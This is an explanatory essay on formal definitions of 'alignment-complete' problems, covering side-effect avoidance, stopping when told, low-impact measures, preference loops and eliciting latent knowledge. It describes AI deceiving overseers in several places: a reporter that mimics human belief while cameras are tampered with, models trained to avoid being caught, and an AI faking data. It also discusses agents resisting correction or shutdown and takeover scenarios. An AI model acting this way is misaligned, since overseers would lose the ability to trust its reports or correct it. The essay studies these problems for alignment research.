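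The term "alignment-complete" is newer than "AI-complete". In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Mikhail Samin (2023) argued that aligning superhuman systems will take a great deal of difficult human thinking. Any system that could do so much of this thinking quickly would itself be superhuman, so people would have to align it first. Samin called that task alignment-complete because solving any problem in this class would "essentially solve alignment down the line".

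One commenter replied that every solution to alignment is alignment-complete, so the label is a tautology. The commenter also asked why making a narrow tool useful for alignment, such as a then-hypothetical superhuman theorem prover, should be as hard as aligning a general superintelligence. The lemmas in a long proof are easier than the whole theorem. Samin answered that a specialized prover would help only as much as some extra mathematicians would, and couldn't contribute to the part that needs the hardest thinking. Another reader objected that checking research often takes less time than producing it.

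The charge of tautology is fair if "alignment-complete" means any problem whose solution would solve alignment, and the only example is alignment itself. It doesn't apply when someone defines a smaller problem independently of alignment and then claims that it is alignment-complete. That claim needs a proof, as did the claim that satisfiability is NP-complete. For example, the claim that stopping when told is alignment-complete could be false.

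We need to know what counts as turning a solution for the target into a solution for alignment. No one seems to have published a formal definition of either label. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, a forum post, loosely compares complete problems to a "hard core" of alignment, an obstacle that every approach runs into. It warns that a problem may be complete for unclear reasons, in which case we may not learn much from identifying it.

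The three definitions below are therefore new. They adapt oracle reductions, the CAPTCHA paper's definition of hardness, and Chow's idea that methods can carry over from one problem to another.

### A definition with a value oracle

Suppose the people concerned rank a finite list of outcomes from best to worst, with each outcome described in at most a page. A value oracle takes any two of these outcomes and returns the one these people would endorse. Whether real people have such a ranking is a separate question.

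A minimal target is **alignment-hard** if a single efficient program can compute the value oracle's answers by querying any solver for the target, whatever the ranking is. It is **alignment-complete** if it is alignment-hard and an efficient program can meet the target by querying the value oracle. Neither program may consult people.

The words "whatever the ranking is" rule out a stored table of answers. If a program had to work for only one ranking of 1,024 outcomes, it could store that ranking in 1,280 bytes and ignore the solver, so even noughts and crosses would count as alignment-hard.

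### Avoiding harmful side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates side effects with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. Suppose we have a perfect solver for this sort of problem. We describe what will happen if the robot does nothing and if it moves the box, and the solver outputs "harmful" whenever moving the box leaves people worse off by their own values.

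We can use this solver to find out whether a town's residents would rather have a marsh or houses. We give it an odd situation in which the marsh survives if the robot stays still, and houses replace it if the robot moves the box. Nobody cares about the box itself, so the houses are the side effect. If the solver answers "harmful", the residents prefer the marsh. A single question to the solver therefore gives us one of the value oracle's answers.

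We can recover the full ranking by sorting. Merge sort, a standard method, sorts the outcomes in pairs, merges the pairs into ordered groups of four, then merges those into groups of eight, and so on. With 1,024 outcomes, this takes ten rounds and at most 9,217 questions, compared with 523,776 if we asked about every pair. Any method needs at least 8,770 questions in the worst case, because each answer has only two possible values and there are more than 2⁸⁷⁶⁹ possible rankings. Finding only the best outcome takes 1,023 questions.

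The reverse direction is easy, since one question to the value oracle settles whether a change is harmful. So this target is alignment-complete. (If the solver had to work from the robot's plans, and not from descriptions of what would happen, it would also have to predict consequences. The value oracle doesn't help with that, so the target might then be harder than the oracle.)

But the result depends on what we require of the solver. A robot that never moves has no side effects, and it behaves the same way whatever people value. Even a solver that approves some plans may reject many harmless ones to be safe. To get the value oracle's answers, we need a solver that reliably approves harmless changes and rejects harmful ones. An engineer who only wants to prevent harm can accept many false alarms, and that easier problem isn't alignment-hard.

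The starting point also has to vary. If the solver can only compare outcomes with today's world, its answers divide them into those that are worse and those that aren't. Two groups of people could agree on that division and still rank the outcomes on each side of it differently.

### Stopping when told

For the target "stop when told", the input specifies whether someone has given the order to stop. The correct response is to stop if they have and continue otherwise.

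Consider two towns, one where people prefer the marsh and another where they prefer the houses. A perfect solver for stopping when told gives the same responses in both towns. Any program that queries it will therefore give the same answer about the marsh in both, and that answer must be wrong in one of them. No reduction exists, however many queries the program makes or however long it runs, so stopping when told isn't alignment-hard under this definition.

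This proof covers only the plain version of the target. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a self-driving car on a highway will probably crash if it suddenly does nothing. Stopping safely would be a better target, but the right way to stop may depend on what people value. If the car can either damage a parked van or drive through a flower bed, its choice gives some information about people's preferences, but perhaps not enough to reconstruct a ranking of marshes, houses and everything else.

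The same kind of argument applies to a more important goal, avoiding human extinction. The definition as stated allows any ranking, including one that puts extinction first. If we restrict it to rankings that real people hold, almost all of them will place extinction very low. The correct answers are then the same for nearly everybody, so we can't use a solver to learn how those people differ about anything else. Preventing extinction may be very difficult, but it isn't alignment-hard in this sense.

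### Do real proposals define harm by people's values?

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, explain that many side effects are negative because they violate users' preferences, which are hard to specify and differ between individuals and cultures. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) goes further, saying an agent has to understand the value of everything in its environment relative to its objective. *The tree of AI alignment on Arbital*, an index to an online encyclopedia, calls a concept "value-laden" if an agent needs complex human goals to evaluate it, and gives "bad side effects" as an example.

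Research on low-impact AI started from the opposite hope. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the idea that an AI which changes little can't cause a catastrophe, and that "change little" should be an easier goal to give it than the full range of human values. Amodei and colleagues offered some support for this, arguing that side effects tend to be bad because they disrupt a world that people have already arranged to suit themselves, and that some, such as knocking over furniture, are bad in most jobs.

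In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) gave the AI the objective u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. To define R, they imagined that the AI switches on only if a signal gets through a wire, and compared the world where the AI switches on with the world where it doesn't. One version of R uses millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI has a low impact if switching it on barely changes the probability of any combination of these facts.

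Once someone has chosen the facts, the right value of R is the same whether the residents want the marsh or the houses, so this version of R is not alignment-hard. Another version uses a large set of possible goals, chosen so that it probably includes whatever people actually want, and penalizes the AI if switching it on makes much difference to any of them. This version involves human values, but the answer doesn't depend on which goals in the set people really have, so it isn't alignment-hard either.

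Later measures have similar features. Relative reachability, which Naiff and Goel review, penalizes actions that make other states of the world harder to reach. Nobody can restore a smashed vase, so smashing one makes every state in which it is whole unreachable. The measure counts those states whether or not anybody wants them.

But such measures can miss what people care about. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. A heavier penalty just shuts the plant down, and a lighter one leaves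 the risk of poison. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

Arbital's *Low impact* describes the same problem using an AI that has to paint every car pink. People will notice their pink cars, which is fine, but if the paint is made of tiny self-copying machines, it may also consume bystanders. An AI that cures cancer with minimal impact might kill people to keep the annual death rate unchanged. Ruling out the bad effects while allowing the good ones seems to require knowing which are which, and low impact was meant to avoid that question. Arbital suggests a fallback in which the AI lists the largest effects of its plan and human operators decide which to allow. The operators then supply the value judgements, so the AI only has to recognize which effects are large.

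### Value-laden is not the same as alignment-hard

A comment in LessWrong's copy of *Low impact* proposes that the agent should predict whether a human would call a change "problematic" and avoid the change if so. If it predicts badly, it may avoid many harmless changes, which at least errs on the side of caution. This target depends on what people think, but what we can learn from it depends on what "problematic" means. If it means "bad", this is the harm solver again. It could also mean "important enough that you should ask me first". People who love the marsh and people who want to build on it would both say that about draining it. A solver for this version gives the same answers for a ranking and its reverse, so it isn't alignment-hard, even though it contains a lot of information about human values.

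It can come very close. Suppose people's values put outcomes on a numerical scale, and the solver reports how far apart any two outcomes are but not which is better. We can use these distances to place every outcome on a line. We would then need only a single answer from a person to learn which end of the line is good.

A yes-or-no definition of hardness hides this. It is more informative to ask how many yes-or-no answers people would still have to give, after we have used a perfect solver as much as we like, before we knew their full ranking of 1,024 outcomes:

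| What the solver can tell us | Answers still needed from people |
|---|---|
| Whether someone has given the order to stop | At least 8,770 |
| Whether an outcome is worse than today's world, if today's world is in the middle of the ranking | At least 7,742 |
| How much a change matters to people, but not whether it is good or bad | 1 |
| Whether any given change leaves people worse off | 0 |

The real numbers would be lower because people's values have a lot of structure. For example, nobody needs to ask whether residents prefer clean water to poisoned water. But the order of the rows wouldn't change, and a researcher could use it to aim for a target near the top of the table that still prevents the harm they are worried about.

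### A CAPTCHA-style definition

Real solvers make mistakes, so we can also adapt the definition of a CAPTCHA. A minimal target is alignment-hard **at level (η, δ)** if a written-out procedure can turn any program that meets the target with probability above η into one that achieves full alignment within a stated time with probability at least δ. Each probability is measured over a stated mix of situations. Full alignment must also be hard by the standard of von Ahn and colleagues, which requires that no current program can achieve it.

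For harmful side effects, the result depends on how we measure full alignment. If we measure it by the share of pairs of outcomes that a system compares correctly, and draw the pairs from the same mix as before, the reduction is immediate and δ equals η, but the proof establishes very little, as with PIX.

A more realistic task would require the system to choose a good outcome from a long list. Suppose a harm solver judges every pair of our 1,024 outcomes correctly except those involving the very worst outcome, which it always rates as the better of the two. The worst outcome appears in 1,023 of the 523,776 pairs, so the solver is right about 99.8% of the time. But any procedure that finds the best outcome when it has an accurate solver will now choose the worst one. It can't detect the problem from the solver's answers, because an accurate solver would give the same answers about people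 who really did rank that outcome first. So if η is 0.998 or below, no procedure can guarantee a better-than-even chance of finding the best outcome.

We get a much better guarantee by limiting the solver's error on every pair, not just on average. Suppose it has at most a 1% chance of error each time it compares a pair, independent of its other errors. If the best outcome has to win ten comparisons in a knockout tournament, it wins all of them with a probability of at least about 90%. So a useful theorem of this kind would need a solver that stays reliable on the questions a search is likely to reach, including questions about strange outcomes that rarely come up in testing.

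Stopping when told also fails this definition, but for a slightly different reason. This definition concerns the values people actually have, so a program that already contained those values would achieve full alignment without using the stopping solver. If someone could write that program, though, full alignment wouldn't be hard. Assuming that full alignment is hard therefore rules the program out, so the procedure must get information about values from the solver, just as "whatever the ranking is" requires for the value oracle. A solver for stopping when told doesn't provide that information.

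To use this definition, researchers would need an exact statement of full alignment that specifies a set of situations, how often each comes up and the right response to each. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* shows how far they are from having one. The post first defines alignment as building the preferences of any chosen person into a smarter machine. It then revises this definition because a perfect brain scan would satisfy it, if the machine simulated the person and let them pause time to think. The revised definition asks for an intelligent machine that quickly learns to share a person's preferences without damaging them. That rules out the brain scan, but it still doesn't provide situations and right responses for scoring a system.

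Researchers would also need to write down the conversion and measure how much success it preserves. They could try this on a small scale today, for example by building a harm solver from a language model, using it to choose from long lists of plans, and asking people who haven't seen its ratings to judge the chosen plans. If those plans were much worse than the solver's average accuracy suggested, the conversion would be losing success as in the 99.8% example.

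### A definition based on methods

Both definitions so far use only the solver's answers, so they can't represent the claim that building a nanny AI takes all the work of building a friendly one. We can adapt Chow's definition to represent it. A minimal target is **alignment-complete by transfer** if the easiest method that achieves it would also produce a fully aligned system with no more than a stated amount of extra work. Without that limit, any target would qualify if people eventually solved alignment after reaching it.

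Avoiding harmful side effects may or may not be alignment-complete, depending on the easiest way to do it. Penalizing changes to a long list of facts would teach us little about getting an AI to act on human values, but much of a method that learns which changes people object to would probably carry over. One technique of this second kind, inverse reward design, treats the objective that designers wrote down as incomplete evidence of what they want. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, it can avoid side effects to some degree. We can't tell from the target alone which method will be easier for powerful systems.

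Stopping when told is a more surprising candidate for alignment-completeness. The easiest way to stop a present-day chatbot is to cut the power to its servers, which doesn't help give an AI human values. A system that could resist would need a different method. *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (2026) explains that researchers coined "corrigibility" for an AI's willingness to let its creator change its preferences. They expected this to be unnatural, because an agent that allows the change will usually do worse by its current preferences. If people found a reliable way to make a very capable system accept correction anyway, the same method might let them instill other goals. Stopping when told could then be alignment-complete by transfer, even though we couldn't learn anything about values from a solver's answers.

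*The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* gives a reason to expect something like this. A system may need to be quite capable before it can learn what a person wants, but by then it can also interfere with the training meant to correct it. That obstacle would affect attempts to teach it either obedience or the whole of human values.

By contrast, in an October 2025 interview published by Robert Wiblin, the alignment researcher Max Harms suggested making corrigibility the AI's only goal. An AI that also aims to make the world good has a reason to resist being shut down, and removing that goal removes the reason. If the approach works because there is no competing goal, it may fail once someone adds human values. The solution for stopping would then not carry over to an AI with those values. At the time of the interview, essentially nobody had tested the idea, and there were no benchmarks,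 training runs or papers on it.

A transfer claim would need experimental evidence. Researchers could develop a training method using only one minimal target, then apply it unchanged to a much broader test of whether a system acts on people's values. They would need to compare the result with what another team achieves in the same time without the method, because otherwise ordinary progress could be mistaken for transfer.

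Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report an experiment with some of these features. Automated researchers proposed training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted and also improved results on a held-out benchmark. This is evidence that methods can carry over between alignment problems. But the automated researchers were trying to improve several safety benchmarks at once, so the experiment doesn't show what a method developed for a single target would do. Improvement on a held-out benchmark also falls far short of full alignment.

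Success on today's systems might not last, either. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment* describes problems that can be solved without a general solution when they first appear, so the early solutions may fail later. A method that makes a weak model stop when told and respect people's wishes might do neither for a model that can tell when it is being tested.

Another way to get from a minimal target to full alignment is to have the system do the remaining research. *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment* argues that an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one that shares human values, and that people could then use it to improve its own alignment over time. Under the transfer definition, this research counts towards the extra work. If the research took a week, following instructions would be alignment-complete in much the sense that Samin had in mind. But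 most of the extra work may be the time people need to check the research, and commenters on Samin's post disagreed about whether checking is easier than doing the work.

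## Do alignment problems resist being stated as oracle problems?

When we ask a value oracle whether a town prefers a marsh or houses, we assume that the town has a preference, that the oracle reports it correctly, and that correct answers are all we need. If these assumptions fail, theorems about oracles could be true and still have little to do with alignment.

### Questions without a single right answer

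The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct resolution. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, applies this to AI. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. If Berlin is right, people's values rank only some pairs of outcomes, and whoever writes the utility function has to invent the missing rankings.

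A group can lack a ranking even if each of its members has one. Suppose the town can have a marsh, houses or a park, and its residents fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Marsh | Houses | Park |
| B | Houses | Park | Marsh |
| C | Park | Marsh | Houses |

Two-thirds of the residents prefer the marsh to the houses, two-thirds prefer the houses to the park, and two-thirds prefer the park to the marsh. A program that compares the marsh with the houses, then the winner with the park, will choose the park. If it starts with the houses and the park, it will choose the marsh.

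Larger majorities make such loops less likely, but when there are many outcomes, only near-unanimous ones rule them out. A loop of n outcomes is impossible if each comparison needs the agreement of more than (n − 1)/n of the residents. Fewer than 1/n would then disagree with any one comparison, so at least one resident would have to agree with all of them, which nobody with a consistent ranking can do. For 1,024 outcomes, this guarantee requires over 99.9% agreement on every pair. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) points out that the limits of voting also apply to training methods that combine many people's preferences.

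Answers can also depend on wording. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72% chose the certain option over a gamble with the same average result when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 people die. If people construct some of their preferences while answering, a value oracle has to treat the wording as part of the input, and it may then give opposite answers about the same two options.

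Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that values change over time and that AI systems may help to change them, for example by making people more willing to let AI act on its own. Whether an act counts as aligned can also depend on when we judge it. Großmann imagines an AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People at the time would reasonably have considered this aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged only by results would call the same act misaligned. Großmann proposes setting the standard in advance.

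The forum post *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* goes further, arguing that alignment isn't the kind of thing anyone can solve. It compares alignment to marriage and geopolitical stability, which have no final solution because people have to keep renegotiating them. A commenter replied that an automated system that was good at managing and negotiating would count as a solution.

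The commenter seems right about this. A thermostat solves the problem of keeping a house at a steady temperature, even though the task never ends. We can state an ongoing task as an oracle problem if each input includes everything that has happened so far and the answer is what to do next. But a thermostat has a set temperature to aim for, whereas the post lists several groups whose wishes an AI might be meant to follow, including users, shareholders, majorities and developers, and these groups want different things.

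Some of these difficulties go away if the question specifies whose preferences count, on what date and in which wording. "If we polled the residents on 1 May using this form, what share would choose the houses?" has a definite answer, unless the AI's reply changes it. Even then, an accurate forecast always exists if small changes in the announcement cause only small changes in the vote. Suppose some residents dislike being predicted, so that when the AI announces a share p, the share who choose the houses is 0.8 − 0.5p. The AI can then announce 53% and be right.

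If the AI can say only which side will win, there may be no accurate forecast, because residents could vote against whatever it says. If they instead go along with whatever it says, either forecast would be accurate, and the AI's choice between them would determine what happens to the marsh.

For questions that remain contested, we can again use promise problems, which accept any answer outside the clear cases. A promise version of the value oracle would have to be right only about comparisons that nearly everyone would settle the same way, however we asked them.

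In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study how to get an AI to report what it knows. They use a similar restriction, which they call "narrow", and require correct answers only to questions that would be unambiguous to someone who understood the situation. They think this may be enough for safety, because if it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong.

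As with any promise problem, the restriction makes reductions harder. Suppose residents clearly prefer a marsh with a footpath to the same marsh without one, but disagree about whether houses would be better than either. The solver must choose the footpath over the plain marsh, but it can answer the other two comparisons either way. It might choose the houses over the footpath, and the plain marsh over the houses. A knockout that compares the footpath with the houses, and then the winner with the plain marsh, would end with the plain marsh, which is clearly worse than the footpath it eliminated in the first round.

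Asking all three questions doesn't help, because the answers form a loop and a program given only the answers can't determine which one is reliable. Whichever option it chooses loses one comparison, which could be the clear one. The promise solver still settles any clear pair, but no program can rely on it to avoid a clearly worse choice from a list of three. The program would need a solver that also reports which questions are contested, and the distinction between clear and contested questions has borderline cases of its own.

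The other reply is to accept a set of answers. A Sudoku with several completions is still a well-defined problem if any completion will do. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* lists three targets of this general kind:

- **Overton pluralism** asks for a reply that sets out the range of reasonable views.
- **Steerable pluralism** asks the system to answer from a viewpoint that the user specifies.
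- **Distributional pluralism** asks for answers that match the spread of opinion in a population.

Spizzirri objects that a system must pick one option when it acts. It then has to weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. A series of arbitrary choices can go wrong even if every option is acceptable. An AI could replace the marsh and footpath with houses, then replace the houses with a marsh without a footpath. Each exchange is defensible, but the town ends up clearly worse off, so the definition has to cover whole plans, not just single steps.

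If Berlin's argument is sound, no oracle can rank everything. Many definite questions remain, but someone has to choose which to ask. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, and Großmann objects that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. The move still helps in stating a formal problem, because there can be an answer to what a given procedure would decide even when there is no answer to what is best.

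### Answers nobody can check

The harm solver gave us the residents' ranking because we stipulated that it was always right. A real AI system might be mistaken or lying, and finding out whether it is is a large part of alignment. A reduction that starts from a faithful solver therefore assumes that much of the hard work is already done.

Interactive proofs and debate offer a reply, since they work with answerers that nobody trusts. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is a good test of how far this reply reaches. Christiano and colleagues introduced the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault:

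1. A predictor takes the current camera view and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.
3. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.
4. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. So the developers train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

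The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know what happened. Two different reporters would answer perfectly in those cases. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video would fool people, which is when the diamond's owner most needs an accurate answer.

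Debate and amplification could make the people who label the training cases much better informed. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample even if every other difficulty with these methods can be solved. The bad reporter can simulate the best-informed people that the training budget allows. The predictor may have learned some fact about transistors with fewer resources than people and their AI assistants would need to discover and explain it. Tampering that exploits this fact would fool even those people.

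The sock test worked because you knew whether you had swapped the socks, so you could mark your friend's answers. In the debate about primes, the judge could check the last claim by arithmetic. A debate about the vault might end with the claim that a certain pattern of numbers inside the predictor means the diamond is gone. The judge can inspect the numbers, but nobody has a definition of "the predictor knows the diamond is gone" that would settle what the numbers mean.

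We can still catch an untrusted answerer if its answers are inconsistent. Suppose the vault defends the diamond 1% of the time and tampers with the camera 1% of the time, and people don't realise that a harmless-looking action leads to tampering. When the AI takes that action, the diamond looks safe 50% of the time, almost always because of tampering. A human simulator attributes half of these cases to a successful defence and half to tampering. It therefore reports defence and tampering about 25% of the time each but hardly ever together, although independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. A direct translator's reports don't show this pattern.

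This check exposes the simulator without anyone knowing where the diamond is. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a more elaborate reporter could detect suspicious correlations and adjust its answers to remove them. They also considered favouring simpler or faster reporters. That could favour the simulator instead, because translating a very detailed model of the world may take more code and more time than imitating a person.

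In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. There is also evidence that models contain knowledge that doesn't appear in their output. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes experiments on "quirky" models in which a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity recovered the right answer when the model's output was wrong. The experimenters could confirm this because, unlike the owner of the vault, they knew the right answers.

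Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave the problem a formal definition. They represent the world and the agent's beliefs about it as diagrams of variables that affect one another. An answer is truthful if it gives a variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. They prove two theorems about agents that perform optimally in training:

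- If the person or program marking the answers makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent imitates the marker. For example, if an engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, which appears in 0.1% of the training examples, an honest agent scores 99.9% and an imitator scores 100%.
- If the marker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between optimal agents may still produce the imitator.

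The second theorem follows almost directly from its assumption. If a method might return any agent with a perfect score, and the imitator has one, the method might return the imitator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, but it is useful because it shows that a solution needs some reason other than training scores for the method to return the honest agent. There may also be ways around the first theorem. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, and rechecking the few examples that most favour the imitator.

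*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under several levels of oversight, tells it which level applies, and then asks it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The model is meant to learn how answers improve with better oversight and continue the trend. But the training scores wouldn't distinguish between two models that give the same answers at every level used in training and different answers for the ideal evaluator.

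The Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer pursues most of the approaches in the ELK report, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a successor, which aims to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to, by detecting when a good result has an unusual cause. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture and that most work on it has paused.

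Interactive proofs therefore don't answer the objection to oracle reductions in cases like the vault. But the objection matters only if engineers want to build an aligned system out of a harm solver, because they would need a solver they can trust. An imaginary solver is enough to show that avoiding harm is as hard as full alignment, just as Cook and Karp didn't need a fast program for satisfiability. The question "Is the diamond in the vault?" also has a right answer, so we can state the problem even when a reply is hard to check.

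ELK even includes an informal reduction from full alignment to the problem of building a reporter that answers unambiguous questions honestly. You ask the reporter what would happen to various possible versions of you over the next 24 hours, such as whether they would eat or come to harm, and choose the version whose judgement you would most trust. The AI predicts which successor that person would choose, repeats this for many steps, and then acts as it predicts the last person would want. This replaces a hard question about the far future with a long series of easier questions about the next day.

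This procedure isn't a reduction under our value-oracle definition, because predicted human choices enter at every step. Errors can also accumulate. If each daily step has a one in 10,000 chance of a bad choice, the chance of at least one over 10,000 steps is 63%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk by changing from day to day. They also admit that narrow questions wouldn't reveal subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement that changes someone's values years later.

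### Systems that give the same answers

The remaining objection is that developers choose data, an objective and a training algorithm, not a system's individual answers, and get whatever system results. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. One version predicts whether the code is correct, and another predicts what the engineer would say. They do equally well in training but differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

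A complete table of inputs and outputs would include the subtle bugs, so the two versions would have different tables, but nobody can inspect the whole table, and training constrains only part of it. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano writes that developers have only crude control over how models extend their training to new situations. If training penalizes bad behaviour that people detect, it may produce a model that behaves well or one that avoids being caught. Christiano guesses that existing alignment and control methods have a 20% to 30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman.

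Even a complete table of a program's behavior would not show whether people can inspect the program for hidden dangers. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except how it behaves. The scrambled and original programs have identical tables, but people can hope to inspect only the original for hidden dangers. If a model's workings could be hidden in its weights this way, studying the finished model might be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to watch training and record each new structure as it forms.

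ARC hopes to use what it learns to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, without having to observe it, and then to train the model to lower that estimate. It already has a method that estimates the average output of certain simple networks from their weights, more efficiently than running them on random inputs. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. The plan also needs a mathematically defined score for good behaviour, which ARC calls the most neglected part of its agenda. Even an approach based on studying the training process therefore has to define what counts as a right answer.

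The best reply to this objection is to make the training method the answer to the problem. Christiano and colleagues state ELK this way. The input is a model design, a training objective and an algorithm, and the answer is a modified design and training procedure. The new procedure must need about as much computation as the old one. The new model must do its original job about as well, and must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Apart from the word "knows", this is a problem with inputs and correct answers. Friedl and colleagues can give an exact definition of honesty because they assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. That assumption sets aside the difficulty of translating between different ways of describing the world, which Christiano and colleagues consider crucial.

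Ordinary reductions are less useful for problems of this kind, because they use only a solver's answers. Suppose we have a method for training models to avoid harmful side effects. We can query the trained models, but that is an ordinary reduction. We can also apply the method to a broader goal, as in the transfer definition of alignment-completeness, but the method may fail there because it depends on something specific to side effects.

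Chaining conversions also increases the computation needed for training. If each conversion adds 10%, ten in a row multiply the total by about 2.6, and the result no longer meets ELK's limit on computation. A training method can also produce different systems on different runs, perhaps a translator on one and a simulator on the next, with the same training score.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has an account of solving alignment that helps to separate the parts that fit an oracle from those that don't. On this account, people have solved alignment if they have built superintelligent agents, avoided a harmful takeover by AI, and gained the main benefits of superintelligence, with a significant share of those benefits coming from the agents themselves. The agents don't have to share human values. The parts compare as follows:

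| Part of the task | Does it have an oracle form? |
|---|---|
| Checking an answer that speaks for itself, such as the factors of a number | Yes, and anyone can multiply the factors to check |
| Finding out whether a cancer drug works and is safe | Yes, but the AI might fake the data |
| Getting an agent to use an ability it has | Only in part, because we also need to know what the agent could have done |
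| Avoiding a takeover | Not from the agent's answers alone, because it also depends on the agent's surroundings |

The last row differs most from the problems that complexity theorists study. People can avoid a takeover by making sure that AI systems are never in a position to attempt one, by giving them motives not to, or by defeating the attempt. Only the motives are a property of the AI. The same system, with the same response to every input, could be harmless where people can stop it and disastrous where they can't. We could add the surroundings to the input, but they include other AI systems and institutions that react to what the system does. Großmann makes a related point, that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together. Unlike reductions, which can be chained together reliably, alignment may therefore not be preserved when systems are combined.

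Much of alignment might still be expressible as an oracle problem. Carlsmith suggests that an AI that answered questions honestly might provide most of what we need, without our having to give it human values. We could ask whether we would regret a plan if we knew more about it, or what ten copies of us would conclude after debating it. Carlsmith thinks the answers to all such questions are roughly all there is to know about what we would value on reflection. This resembles a Turing reduction from human values to honesty, except that the hypothetical versions of us may disagree, and we would have to decide which to trust.
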